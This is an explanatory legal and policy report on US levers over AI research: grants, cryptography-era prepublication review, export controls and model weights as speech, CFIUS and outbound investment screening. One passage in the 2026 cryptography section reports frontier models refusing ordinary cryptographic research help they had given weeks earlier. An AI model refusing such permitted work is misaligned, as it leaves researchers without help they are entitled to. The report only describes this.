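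Presidents have less power over grants, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend for the general welfare. Grant conditions therefore normally need a basis in statute. But many statutes leave agencies a lot of discretion, and presidents can influence how agencies use it. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a framework for screening customers who order synthetic DNA, intended to stop terrorists from obtaining the materials for a biological weapon. Recipients of federal research money would have to follow the framework. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

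In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would give political appointees more control over grants. Appointees would check whether each competitive award "demonstrably" advances the president's priorities, according to *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the rule. Agencies could also end a grant in the "national interest" with limited procedural protection for the recipient (Greenberg Traurig, *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*). Officials could therefore stop funding AI research they disliked without setting any conditions specific to AI.

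The proposal drew almost half a million responses and threats of lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then blocked it until December 11, 2026, in the same stopgap law that funds Genesis. The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reported. Courts have also limited the administration's power to end grants. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration had cut environmental grants illegally, according to AIP.

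### Research security rules

Many newer conditions deal with researchers' foreign ties, especially to China. In 2018 the NSF limited some program manager jobs to U.S. citizens and people applying for citizenship. A January 2021 presidential memorandum told agencies to require grant applicants to disclose foreign jobs and funding. It also called for research security programs at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding.

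The CHIPS and Science Act went further and barred participants in "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federal research projects. These programs, often Chinese, reward researchers for acts such as handing over intellectual property or hiding their foreign ties. The Defense Department also lists foreign institutions it considers a threat to American research, and it added two Chinese universities in July 2026, according to AIP. The same month, the House passed a defense bill that would keep certain foreign nationals out of nonpublic areas of Energy Department laboratories.

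An agency can reject an application or suspend an award when a researcher conceals foreign support, which gives universities a strong reason to comply. But the rules mainly govern who takes part in a project, so a foreign laboratory can still read any results the team publishes.

### How agencies use conditions on AI

In 2023 the Department of Housing and Urban Development gave public housing officials money for security cameras. Some officials used facial recognition to watch their tenants, and the department found that they had broken no rule. It banned automated surveillance in later grants. Bateyko and Levy (2025) use this case in *One Bad NOFO?* to show that the notice advertising a grant matters because agencies can rarely add rules once the funding has begun.

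Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 grant notices that nondefense agencies posted between 2009 and 2024. They searched the text for terms such as "machine learning" and "model weight", got 633 matches, and read each one to remove irrelevant mentions. Of the 407 notices that remained, 124 funded research on AI or its applications, 108 funded education and training, and 60 paid for AI tools. Another 109 suggested AI as a way to meet another goal, and six encouraged partnerships with industry.

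Only nine notices set explicit conditions on AI. Some required applicants to disclose how they would use AI. A 2018 Justice Department program on human trafficking required grantees to deliver their AI prototypes for outside auditing. Other notices discouraged or banned AI. For example, one environmental program would not fund "black box" methods.

These results show that civilian agencies rarely used a power they already had. OMB's AI policies under both Biden and Trump exempted grants from the safeguards they required for the government's own AI. The results cannot show how much the government controls AI research, because Bateyko and Levy left out defense and intelligence agencies, and their collection contained no notices from the NSF or the National Institutes of Health, two of the largest research funders. Many agencies also do not upload their full notices to the site Bateyko and Levy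 searched.

The Trump administration has also tried to use funding to weaken state AI regulation. The 2025 AI Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related money, and to limit funding if those laws might make the funding less effective. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states with AI laws it considers too burdensome. The plan says agencies must act within existing law, which could be a serious obstacle. Congress created the broadband program to expand internet access, so a state could argue that Commerce has no authority to add a condition about AI.

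### Companies that need no federal money

Universities often cannot afford to lose federal research money, and a CHIPS Act subsidy can be worth billions to a manufacturer. Frontier AI companies depend much less on federal money. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion the same year, so the full amount would have been about 1 percent of it. A company might still accept conditions to protect its reputation or win future government business, but it could also refuse them. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a serious dispute over contract terms in 2026.

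The government could put more pressure on such a company through its suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are federal contractors and major cloud providers, so barring contractors from dealing with firms that ignore the government's terms could cut a frontier developer off from the computing it needs. The Institute for Law & AI, which suggested this ban, calls it novel and aggressive but thinks courts would probably uphold it.

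That seems optimistic after the vaccine rulings, which concerned the contractors' own workers. A ban on dealing with outside companies would have even less to do with efficient purchasing. It could also raise a free speech problem. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled their speech outside the funded program. If model weights count as speech, a company could make a similar argument against a condition that stopped it from publishing a model built with its own money.

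The government can also attach terms to resources other than money. AI companies need sites with enough electricity for their data centers, and the Energy Department has opened some of its land to developers. AIP lists a July 2026 announcement that the department's nuclear weapons agency had chosen a company for an AI data center and energy project at its Savannah River site in South Carolina. A lease for such a site could include security requirements, but a developer that found them too strict could build on private land instead.

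## 1975 to 1999: the cryptography disputes and the limits on controlling research

Universities and companies can turn down federal research money and the terms that come with it. In the mid-1970s, academics began to publish work on cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had the field almost to itself. The government could not easily control the academics through either money or secrecy law.

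### Asking researchers to hold back

In 1975 an NSA official told the National Science Foundation that only the NSA could legally fund cryptographic research. The foundation found no such law and kept making grants, but agreed to send proposals to the NSA for technical comments. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that researchers who presented such work at an international conference might break the arms export rules. The conference went ahead and the government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using those rules to require licenses for private researchers' cryptographic ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

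In January 1979, the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, warned publicly that open publication could help foreign governments adopt codes the NSA could not read, and could expose weaknesses in the codes the United States used. He wanted a dialogue with academics and raised the possibility of new legislation.

In response, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary prepublication review, in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and the agency could ask for changes or a delay. An advisory committee would hear disputes, but an author could always refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist whose own patent application had briefly come under a secrecy order, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage the field.

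No complete record of the reviews is public. Accounts from the 1980s suggest that researchers submitted around 200 papers and that the NSA objected to only a handful. The system failed in one of these cases. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed, but a reviewer had already passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

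Biologists received a similar request in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the U.S. government, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to order this, but the journals delayed publication.

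Officials looked for a way to share the full papers only with scientists who needed them, but ran into problems with export controls and freedom of information law. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government was stricter than the American one and required Fouchier to obtain an export license before sending his final manuscript to *Science*.

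Requests of this kind can cause months of delay. They work best on people who have a reason to stay on good terms with the government, such as contractors or grant recipients, and they have no effect on a researcher elsewhere who makes the same discovery.

### The 1985 directive on open research

In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials also worried that the Soviet Union was collecting useful technology from American universities. President Reagan settled the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which keeps the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the research and may not restrict publication by inventing a looser category, such as "sensitive".

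Fundamental research here means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A university team's federally funded study of how AI models reason would normally qualify, but a frontier company's secret training method would not, because the company neither takes federal money for it nor plans to publish it.

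The directive also has an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. statutes", so export control law still applies. Later administrations have reaffirmed NSDD-189, but it is a presidential policy, so a president could replace it without asking Congress.

### The encryption export cases

Until the end of 1996 the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition. Anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a license, and officials regarded posting it on the internet as an export because foreigners could download it.

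In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. The department said he did, and did not concede that the paper was exempt until after he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write and read, is speech, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Clinton administration then moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's rules, the EAR, and Bernstein challenged those too.

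In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the West Coast ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for some applications, and did not let applicants ask a court to review a refusal.

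The panel did not hold that all software is speech. It expressly left open whether object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly, is protected, although Mark and Scher read the decision as denying that protection. The court later agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. Commerce relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed the remaining dispute in 2003.

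Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Commerce told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a license, but would need one for the same code in electronic form. The trial judge sided with the government because he thought encryption source code was mainly functional. In April 2000 another federal appeals court reversed that ruling. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid, partly because Commerce had just changed them.

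Neither case produced a lasting ruling on whether the government may license the export of code. The Supreme Court never heard either case, and in 1996 a judge in Washington ruled for the government in a similar dispute over a disk of encryption code. In 2001 a New York appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

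### Why open-weight models mostly escape export controls

Most published technology and software falls outside the EAR. Under the regulations, technology or software counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. An author can also send a manuscript to foreign editors and reviewers if the aim is to publish it. A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

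A company that posts its model weights for anyone to download therefore normally takes them outside the EAR, and it does not need approval first. Some open-weight licenses limit who may use or redistribute a model, so whether the exclusion covers those models could be disputed. The exclusion covers only what the company released, so it does not allow the company to ship controlled chips abroad or share unpublished details of how it trained the model.

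The exclusion is part of a regulation, and Commerce has narrowed it before. Some published encryption software remains under the EAR unless the publisher meets certain conditions. Since 2020 the department has also claimed control over files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun rule is the closer precedent for AI because it covers files that a machine can use directly but not ordinary discussion of gun design.

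Commerce could try to add a similar exception for the weights of very capable models, and it would not have to take public comments first. But its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule controlled only the weights of certain closed models, not those of open-weight models. The exception would be much easier to challenge under the First Amendment than a rule against selling secret weights to a foreign buyer.

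### Are model weights speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. The weights are trillions of parameters that nobody discusses one by one. Mark and Scher compare the weights to object code because both are instructions to a machine.

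They illustrate the distinction with a skyscraper. The architect's design is partly expressive, but the government can still regulate the elevator shafts and fire exits, even though their plans also communicate ideas to engineers and masons. Similarly, a rule on model weights could address what a model does without punishing anyone for describing how it works.

Mark and Scher acknowledge an objection to this analogy. A building's structure and appearance serve different purposes, but a language model's function is to produce language, so it may be impossible to regulate the functional part of the model without also regulating the expressive part.

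Numbers that people cannot read can also carry protected speech. A digital film file consists of such numbers, and a ban on the film would plainly restrict speech. The government could answer that the file reproduces what a director chose to express, while a model's weights can generate countless texts that nobody chose. This answer is weaker when researchers publish weights so that others can check a result or study how the model works. The weights are then part of the scientific report, much as Snuffle's source code was for Bernstein.

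In Mark and Scher's view, a model has no speech rights of its own, but the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce, as an amplified form of that person's speech. A government rule on which questions a model may answer could therefore restrict users' speech even if the First Amendment did not protect the model's weights.

A ruling that weights are speech might not decide a case, because under the approach in *Junger* the government could still defend a restriction by pointing to what the weights do. Its argument would be much stronger if it could show that a particular model would give many people practical help in building a biological weapon than if it relied on a general wish to keep American technology ahead.

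### Banning a paper and licensing a model

Mark and Scher distinguish between two policies that people often discuss together. A ban on publishing certain AI research would be a classic prior restraint and therefore very hard to defend. A licensing scheme would require developers to show that a model is safe before they train it, release its weights or offer access to it. Mark and Scher call this an administrative prior restraint and think courts would probably allow it, even if models have some First Amendment protection.

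Courts accept some licensing of speech if the procedure is fair. The Supreme Court set the main conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The board had to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and make sure a judge could rule promptly. The *Bernstein* panel found that the licensing rules for encryption did not meet these conditions.

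Officials still have wide discretion over export licensing, and the current statute exempts most of their decisions from ordinary judicial review. If a court treated weights as speech, EAR licensing of published weights could fail for the same reasons as the encryption rules. Mark and Scher are more optimistic about a new scheme that Congress would design with proper safeguards, modeled on the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. They think agencies lack the authority under existing law to create one.

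### The cryptography findings of 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

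The companies handled later findings differently. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

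The companies did not mention any order or statute that required this. Three days earlier, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) had written in their own statement that American companies had "disclosed discoveries". The agencies cited a June executive order on moving to newer encryption, but no order to the companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, instead referred to promises the companies had made in the White House Accord. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

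The government seems to have asked for more than silence about these findings. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Geo News, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive work, first access to significant findings, and limits on what customers could do with the models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

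Other accounts differ on how firm the request was and how far the companies followed it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether all the companies complied. *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (Democracy Now!, 2026) reported that the NSA had "directed" the companies to limit their research, and called the agency's legal authority unclear. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed the reports of a pause on December 8. But the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

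There is no public evidence that the government used a legal power to obtain the withholding or the pauses, though a secret order is possible. From what is known, the withholding and the pauses most resemble the voluntary review of the 1980s. Fischer and colleagues had thought such review unlikely to return for AI unless security concerns became much greater.

The companies also had reasons to agree that were unrelated to legal compulsion. Security researchers often delay publishing a flaw until people can fix it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work should happen. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so the companies knew what officials could do. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade, but may not coerce, a company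 to stop supporting someone's speech. A researcher challenging the NSA's requests would need evidence of a threat, and private conversations rarely leave any.

The case for restraint is that a practical attack on common encryption could expose banks and private messages before the encryption was replaced. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. But the security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

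Academics have less say than in 1981, when each author could refuse the NSA's request, because a company that changes its model's safeguards affects every researcher who relies on the model. Grubbs (2026) reported in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that frontier models were refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary cryptographic research that they would have assisted weeks earlier. The First Amendment does not restrict a private company's own decision to refuse, so these researchers would have a First Amendment claim only if the government had coerced the company.

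If the companies stopped cooperating, the government could restrict some of the work under existing law. It could classify research done under its own contracts and impose a secrecy order on a patent application. The EAR probably apply to some unpublished code-breaking technology. Commerce could then require a license before a company shared it with a foreign employee in the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export" to that person's country. This would seriously burden companies that employ many foreign experts. But American employees could continue the research, and under the current exclusion the company could generally publish a paper about the weakness without a license.

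## From 1988: screening investment into and out of the United States

A foreign company that cannot get an export license for an American technology may try to buy the business that owns it, or invest enough to learn how it works. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews such deals for national security risk. Since January 2025 the Treasury has also restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies.

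### From takeovers to minority stakes

President Ford created CFIUS in 1975, when oil-producing countries were investing heavily in the United States. At first it mostly monitored investment. In 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, Congress gave the president the power to block foreign takeovers, according to Fischer and colleagues. That law, the Exon-Florio amendment, became section 721 of the DPA and, unlike most of the act, has no expiry date. In 2007, after a dispute over a United Arab Emirates firm's plan to run operations at six American ports, Congress wrote the committee into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

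These laws covered only deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. A Pentagon report then warned that Chinese investors were avoiding CFIUS review through joint ventures, early-stage funding and minority stakes in startups working on AI, robotics and chips. An investor with 5 percent of a startup and an observer on its board can learn a great deal about its technology without controlling the company.

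Congress responded with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). CFIUS can now review some noncontrolling investments in "TID U.S. businesses", which deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Data matters because a foreign government could exploit, for example, Americans' health records. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, has no minimum size for these investments, but the investor must get at least one of three things:

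- access to important technical information that the company has not made public
- a seat on the board, a seat as an observer, or the right to nominate someone for one
- a say in the company's substantive decisions about its technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

Some frontier AI companies may not count as critical technology businesses. The legal definition, which CFIUS reprints in its annual report for 2025, refers to export control lists, nuclear rules and lists of dangerous pathogens, and does not mention AI. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that President Biden had identified AI as a critical technology in Executive Order 14083 of 2022, but that order concerns the risks CFIUS should weigh when it reviews a deal, not the legal definition.

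An AI company therefore qualifies if it makes something on those lists. The weights of certain closed models are on Commerce's export control list only because of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, so their status is unclear. An is-informed letter may not be enough to qualify a company, because it imposes a license requirement without adding anything to the list. A company could also qualify under the regulations by collecting sensitive data, such as health or financial information, generally on more than a million people. A popular chatbot may well collect that much.

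### How a review works

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", which means the government can reopen it only in special cases, such as a false statement or a broken agreement. An unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely.

Filing is mandatory in two situations. The first is when a foreign government has a large stake in an investor that buys a "substantial interest" in a TID business. The eCFR's *Substantial interest* provision sets the threshold for the purchase at 25 percent of the votes. The second is when the business has a critical technology that would need an American export license, or similar authorization, to go to the investor's country. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export Controls* explains that this test can apply even if the company has never exported anything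 and never plans to.

| Stage | Time limit | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration (an optional short form) | 30 days | CFIUS clears the deal, asks for a full notice, starts its own review or reaches no conclusion |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days | CFIUS clears the deal, with or without conditions, or investigates |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | CFIUS clears the deal, with or without conditions, or refers it to the president |
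| President's decision | 15 days | The president allows, suspends or prohibits the deal |

A full notice can therefore take up to 120 days after CFIUS accepts it, and longer if the companies withdraw it and start again. Companies withdrew 61 of the notices they filed in 2025. They refiled 51 of them, abandoned seven deals over security concerns and dropped three for commercial reasons. CFIUS cleared 67 percent of that year's deals within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting time when lapses in government funding paused the deadlines.

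CFIUS can also clear a deal with conditions, usually set out in a mitigation agreement. These agreements can limit the transfer of trade secrets, keep certain operations in the United States, separate computer networks or require a government-approved security officer. For an AI company, such terms could bar a foreign investor's staff from accessing model weights and stop the company from moving the weights abroad. CFIUS adopted conditions for about 12 percent of the notices filed in 2025 and was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of that year. The Trump administration wants fewer and shorter agreements, according to Mondaq's *Foreign Investment Into the United States*.

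Conditions imposed under section 721 must address a risk that the foreign investment creates. If an AI company's models would be just as dangerous without that investment, section 721 is a poor basis for telling the company how to test them.

To prohibit a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might threaten national security, and conclude that other laws cannot adequately address the risk. Courts cannot review those findings, but they can review whether the process was fair. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up four wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Ralls had filed with CFIUS only after buying them.

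In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The government must tell a company what it is doing, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond. The court did not let Ralls see classified evidence or dispute the president's judgment about security. If the government blocks a deal before it closes, the buyer may also have less property to defend than Ralls had.

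### Deals that presidents have prohibited

Presidents have issued 11 such orders since 1988. The first made a Chinese company give up MAMCO, an aerospace manufacturer, in 1990. The Congressional Research Service lists the others:

| Year | U.S. business | Foreign buyer | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Four wind farm projects | Ralls | Renewable energy |
| 2016 | Aixtron | Grand Chip | Semiconductors |
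| 2017 | Lattice | Canyon Bridge | Semiconductors |
| 2018 | Qualcomm | Broadcom | Semiconductors |
| 2020 | StayNTouch | Shiji | Software |
| 2020 | Musical.ly | ByteDance | Digital platform |
| 2024 | Real estate | MineOne | Cryptocurrency mining |
| 2025 | U.S. Steel | Nippon Steel | Steel |
| 2025 | Jupiter Systems | Suirui | Audiovisual equipment |
| 2026 | Emcore | HieFo | Semiconductors |

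The Institute for Law & AI counted six orders from 2012 to 2024, three of them on chips, but the MineOne order of May 2024 makes seven for that period. The Emcore case now brings the number of chip cases to four. The institute also described all the buyers as Chinese, although Broadcom was based in Singapore at the time. None of the orders concerned an AI developer or a company that designs the leading chips for training models.

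The two latest orders applied to deals that had already closed. In *CFIUS Risk Lessons From Chips Biz Divestment Order*, Sofield, Satira and Haley (2026) see the Emcore order as a sign that the administration will undo even cheap purchases if they involve sensitive technology and ties to China. When Suirui did not sell Jupiter Systems, the Justice Department sued. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the department called this the first federal lawsuit of its kind to enforce a president's order.

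The list understates CFIUS's influence because most troubled deals never reach the president. For example, a Chinese fund and its target Xcerra, which made chip-testing equipment, abandoned their deal in 2018 when they could not get CFIUS approval. Fischer and colleagues include it among the deals that President Trump blocked, but he issued no order.

President Biden prohibited the sale of U.S. Steel in January 2025, but President Trump reopened the review and allowed the sale that June under a national security agreement. The agreement gave the government a "golden share", which carries no right to profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. By contrast, the government's stake in Intel is a large ownership interest with few special powers.

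If a foreign investor wants to buy into an AI company, a future president could demand a similar veto, for example over moving the company's data centers abroad. But the government got this share because Nippon Steel needed its permission, and an AI company needs no such permission if it has no foreign deal pending.

### A state fund buys into a frontier AI company

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund buys 2 percent of a frontier AI company in non-voting shares. Assume the company is a TID business and the fund's country is not one of the few, such as Britain and Australia, whose investors can be exempt from some of the rules. CFIUS's power to act then depends mostly on what else the fund gets with the shares.

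| What the fund gets | Can CFIUS review the deal? |
|---|---|
| Shares and ordinary financial reports | Almost certainly not |
| Shares and briefings on unpublished training methods | Yes |
| Shares and an observer's seat on the board | Yes |
| Shares and a veto over major business decisions | Probably, as a deal that could give it control |

Cleary Gottlieb notes that CFIUS reads "control" broadly, to mean something closer to substantial influence. If the fund has such control, CFIUS can review the deal even if the company is not a TID business.

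The fund could also invest indirectly, through an American-run venture fund. According to an example in the regulations, reproduced in the eCFR, CFIUS cannot review such an investment when the foreign investor sits on the venture fund's advisory board but has no power over the venture fund's decisions and no access to the company's secrets.

Even if CFIUS can review the deal, the state fund might not have to file. The filing rule for foreign governments applies only at 25 percent of the votes or more, and this fund has none. The export license test could still require a filing if the fund gets a board observer or technical briefings and exporting the company's technology to the fund's country would require a license. If the fund gets only shares now and the company gives it an observer's seat next year, CFIUS could review that change.

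A large investor can also have influence without any of these rights. A company that hopes the investor will help pay for its next data center has a reason to keep it happy, and CFIUS has no power over this kind of influence.

Gulf state funds have invested in leading American AI companies. In 2024, a subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of reportedly non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. MGX, another Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, joined OpenAI's funding round that October and xAI's in December. Qatar's state fund also invested in xAI in 2024 and in Anthropic in 2025.

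The terms of these investments are mostly private, and the law keeps even the existence of a CFIUS filing confidential. The committee publishes total notices by country, covering every industry and including refilings. From 2023 to 2025, investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 full notices, Saudi investors 10 and Qatari investors five. Public records therefore do not show whether CFIUS reviewed any of the AI investments, or whether the funds gave up technical access to avoid a review.

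### American money going to China

In August 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on American investment in Chinese technology. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that he used IEEPA because no statute dealt specifically with such investment. The order's rationale was that American investors bring money as well as intangible benefits that help companies succeed, such as management advice and contacts.

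The Treasury's rule under that order, 31 CFR part 850, took effect on January 2, 2025. It applies to Americans, and to foreign companies they control, when they invest in Chinese-linked companies that work on AI, chips or quantum computing. It also forbids Americans from directing a prohibited investment by a foreign firm. Investors must determine for themselves whether the rule prohibits a deal, or allows it but requires them to notify the Treasury within 30 days after closing. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury does not review each deal in advance.

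For AI, the answer depends partly on the model's intended use and partly on how many computing operations the developer uses to train it. The proposal in the last column dates from October 2026.

| AI system the Chinese company is developing | Rule in force since January 2025 | Treasury's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited | Prohibited |
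| Intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations, or intended for uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots | Notification | Prohibited |
| Any other AI system | No AI restriction | Prohibited |

Chinese developers can build strong models below the highest threshold. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the level at which the rule prohibits investment. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1's release in January 2025 caused a sharp fall in American technology shares. Unless such a model was for military or surveillance use, an American could have invested in its development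 and would only have had to notify the Treasury.

Congress gave the program its own statute in December 2025, when it passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The act extended the program to countries including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to technologies such as hypersonic systems (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). It authorizes the Treasury to prohibit investments but does not require it to (*Outbound Investment*, blog post, 2025). The act will lapse after seven years unless Congress renews it.

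The statute makes the program easier to defend in court, because Congress has now clearly authorized the limits that Del Terzo considered vulnerable to legal challenge. But the 2025 rule stays in force until the Treasury replaces it, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026).

The Treasury's proposal, published on October 22, 2026, would drop the computing thresholds and prohibit investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's term for AI. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that AI was advancing too fast for a single threshold to identify advanced models. The new definition would cover almost anything that runs on a model, including AI agents, industrial robots and self-driving cars.

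The proposal would also make it harder for companies to escape the rule by moving. The Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an investment by the American firm Benchmark in Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved its base to Singapore. Under the new definition, a company's main place of business could be where it does most of its work, even if its official headquarters is elsewhere. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) notes that the Treasury also added biotechnology, which is not among the technologies that Congress listed in the act.

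Public comments were due by December 7, 2026, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by March 13, 2027. The 2025 computing thresholds therefore still applied in early December 2026.

### Rivals and capital

Fischer and colleagues thought CFIUS could help prevent rivals from acquiring chip technology and early-stage AI work through investment, but a rival that cannot buy a stake can still read published papers, hire people or steal secrets. The researchers expected tighter screening to reduce investment in American technology companies, and in 2021 they saw no organized government plan to make up for the loss.

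Losing Chinese investors probably matters less to frontier AI companies today than losing Gulf ones, because Gulf state funds are among the few investors that can put billions of dollars into a single company. The Trump administration's 2025 investment policy tries to avoid losing such investors by offering a fast track to those from allied and partner countries. It also seeks more authority over sensitive technologies, "especially AI", according to Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*. A fast track makes sense if officials can verify that an investor will not pass technology to China. Otherwise, it weakens the screening of the largest investments.

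The effect of the outbound rule is even harder to measure. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications on chips and AI in the program's first 21 months. That figure does not show how many investors stayed away, or whether the Chinese companies found the money elsewhere. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology as surely as technology transfer can. This argument is strongest for early-stage investors who advise a startup and introduce it to customers, and weaker for investors who only buy shares on a stock exchange, whose purchases the proposal would exempt.

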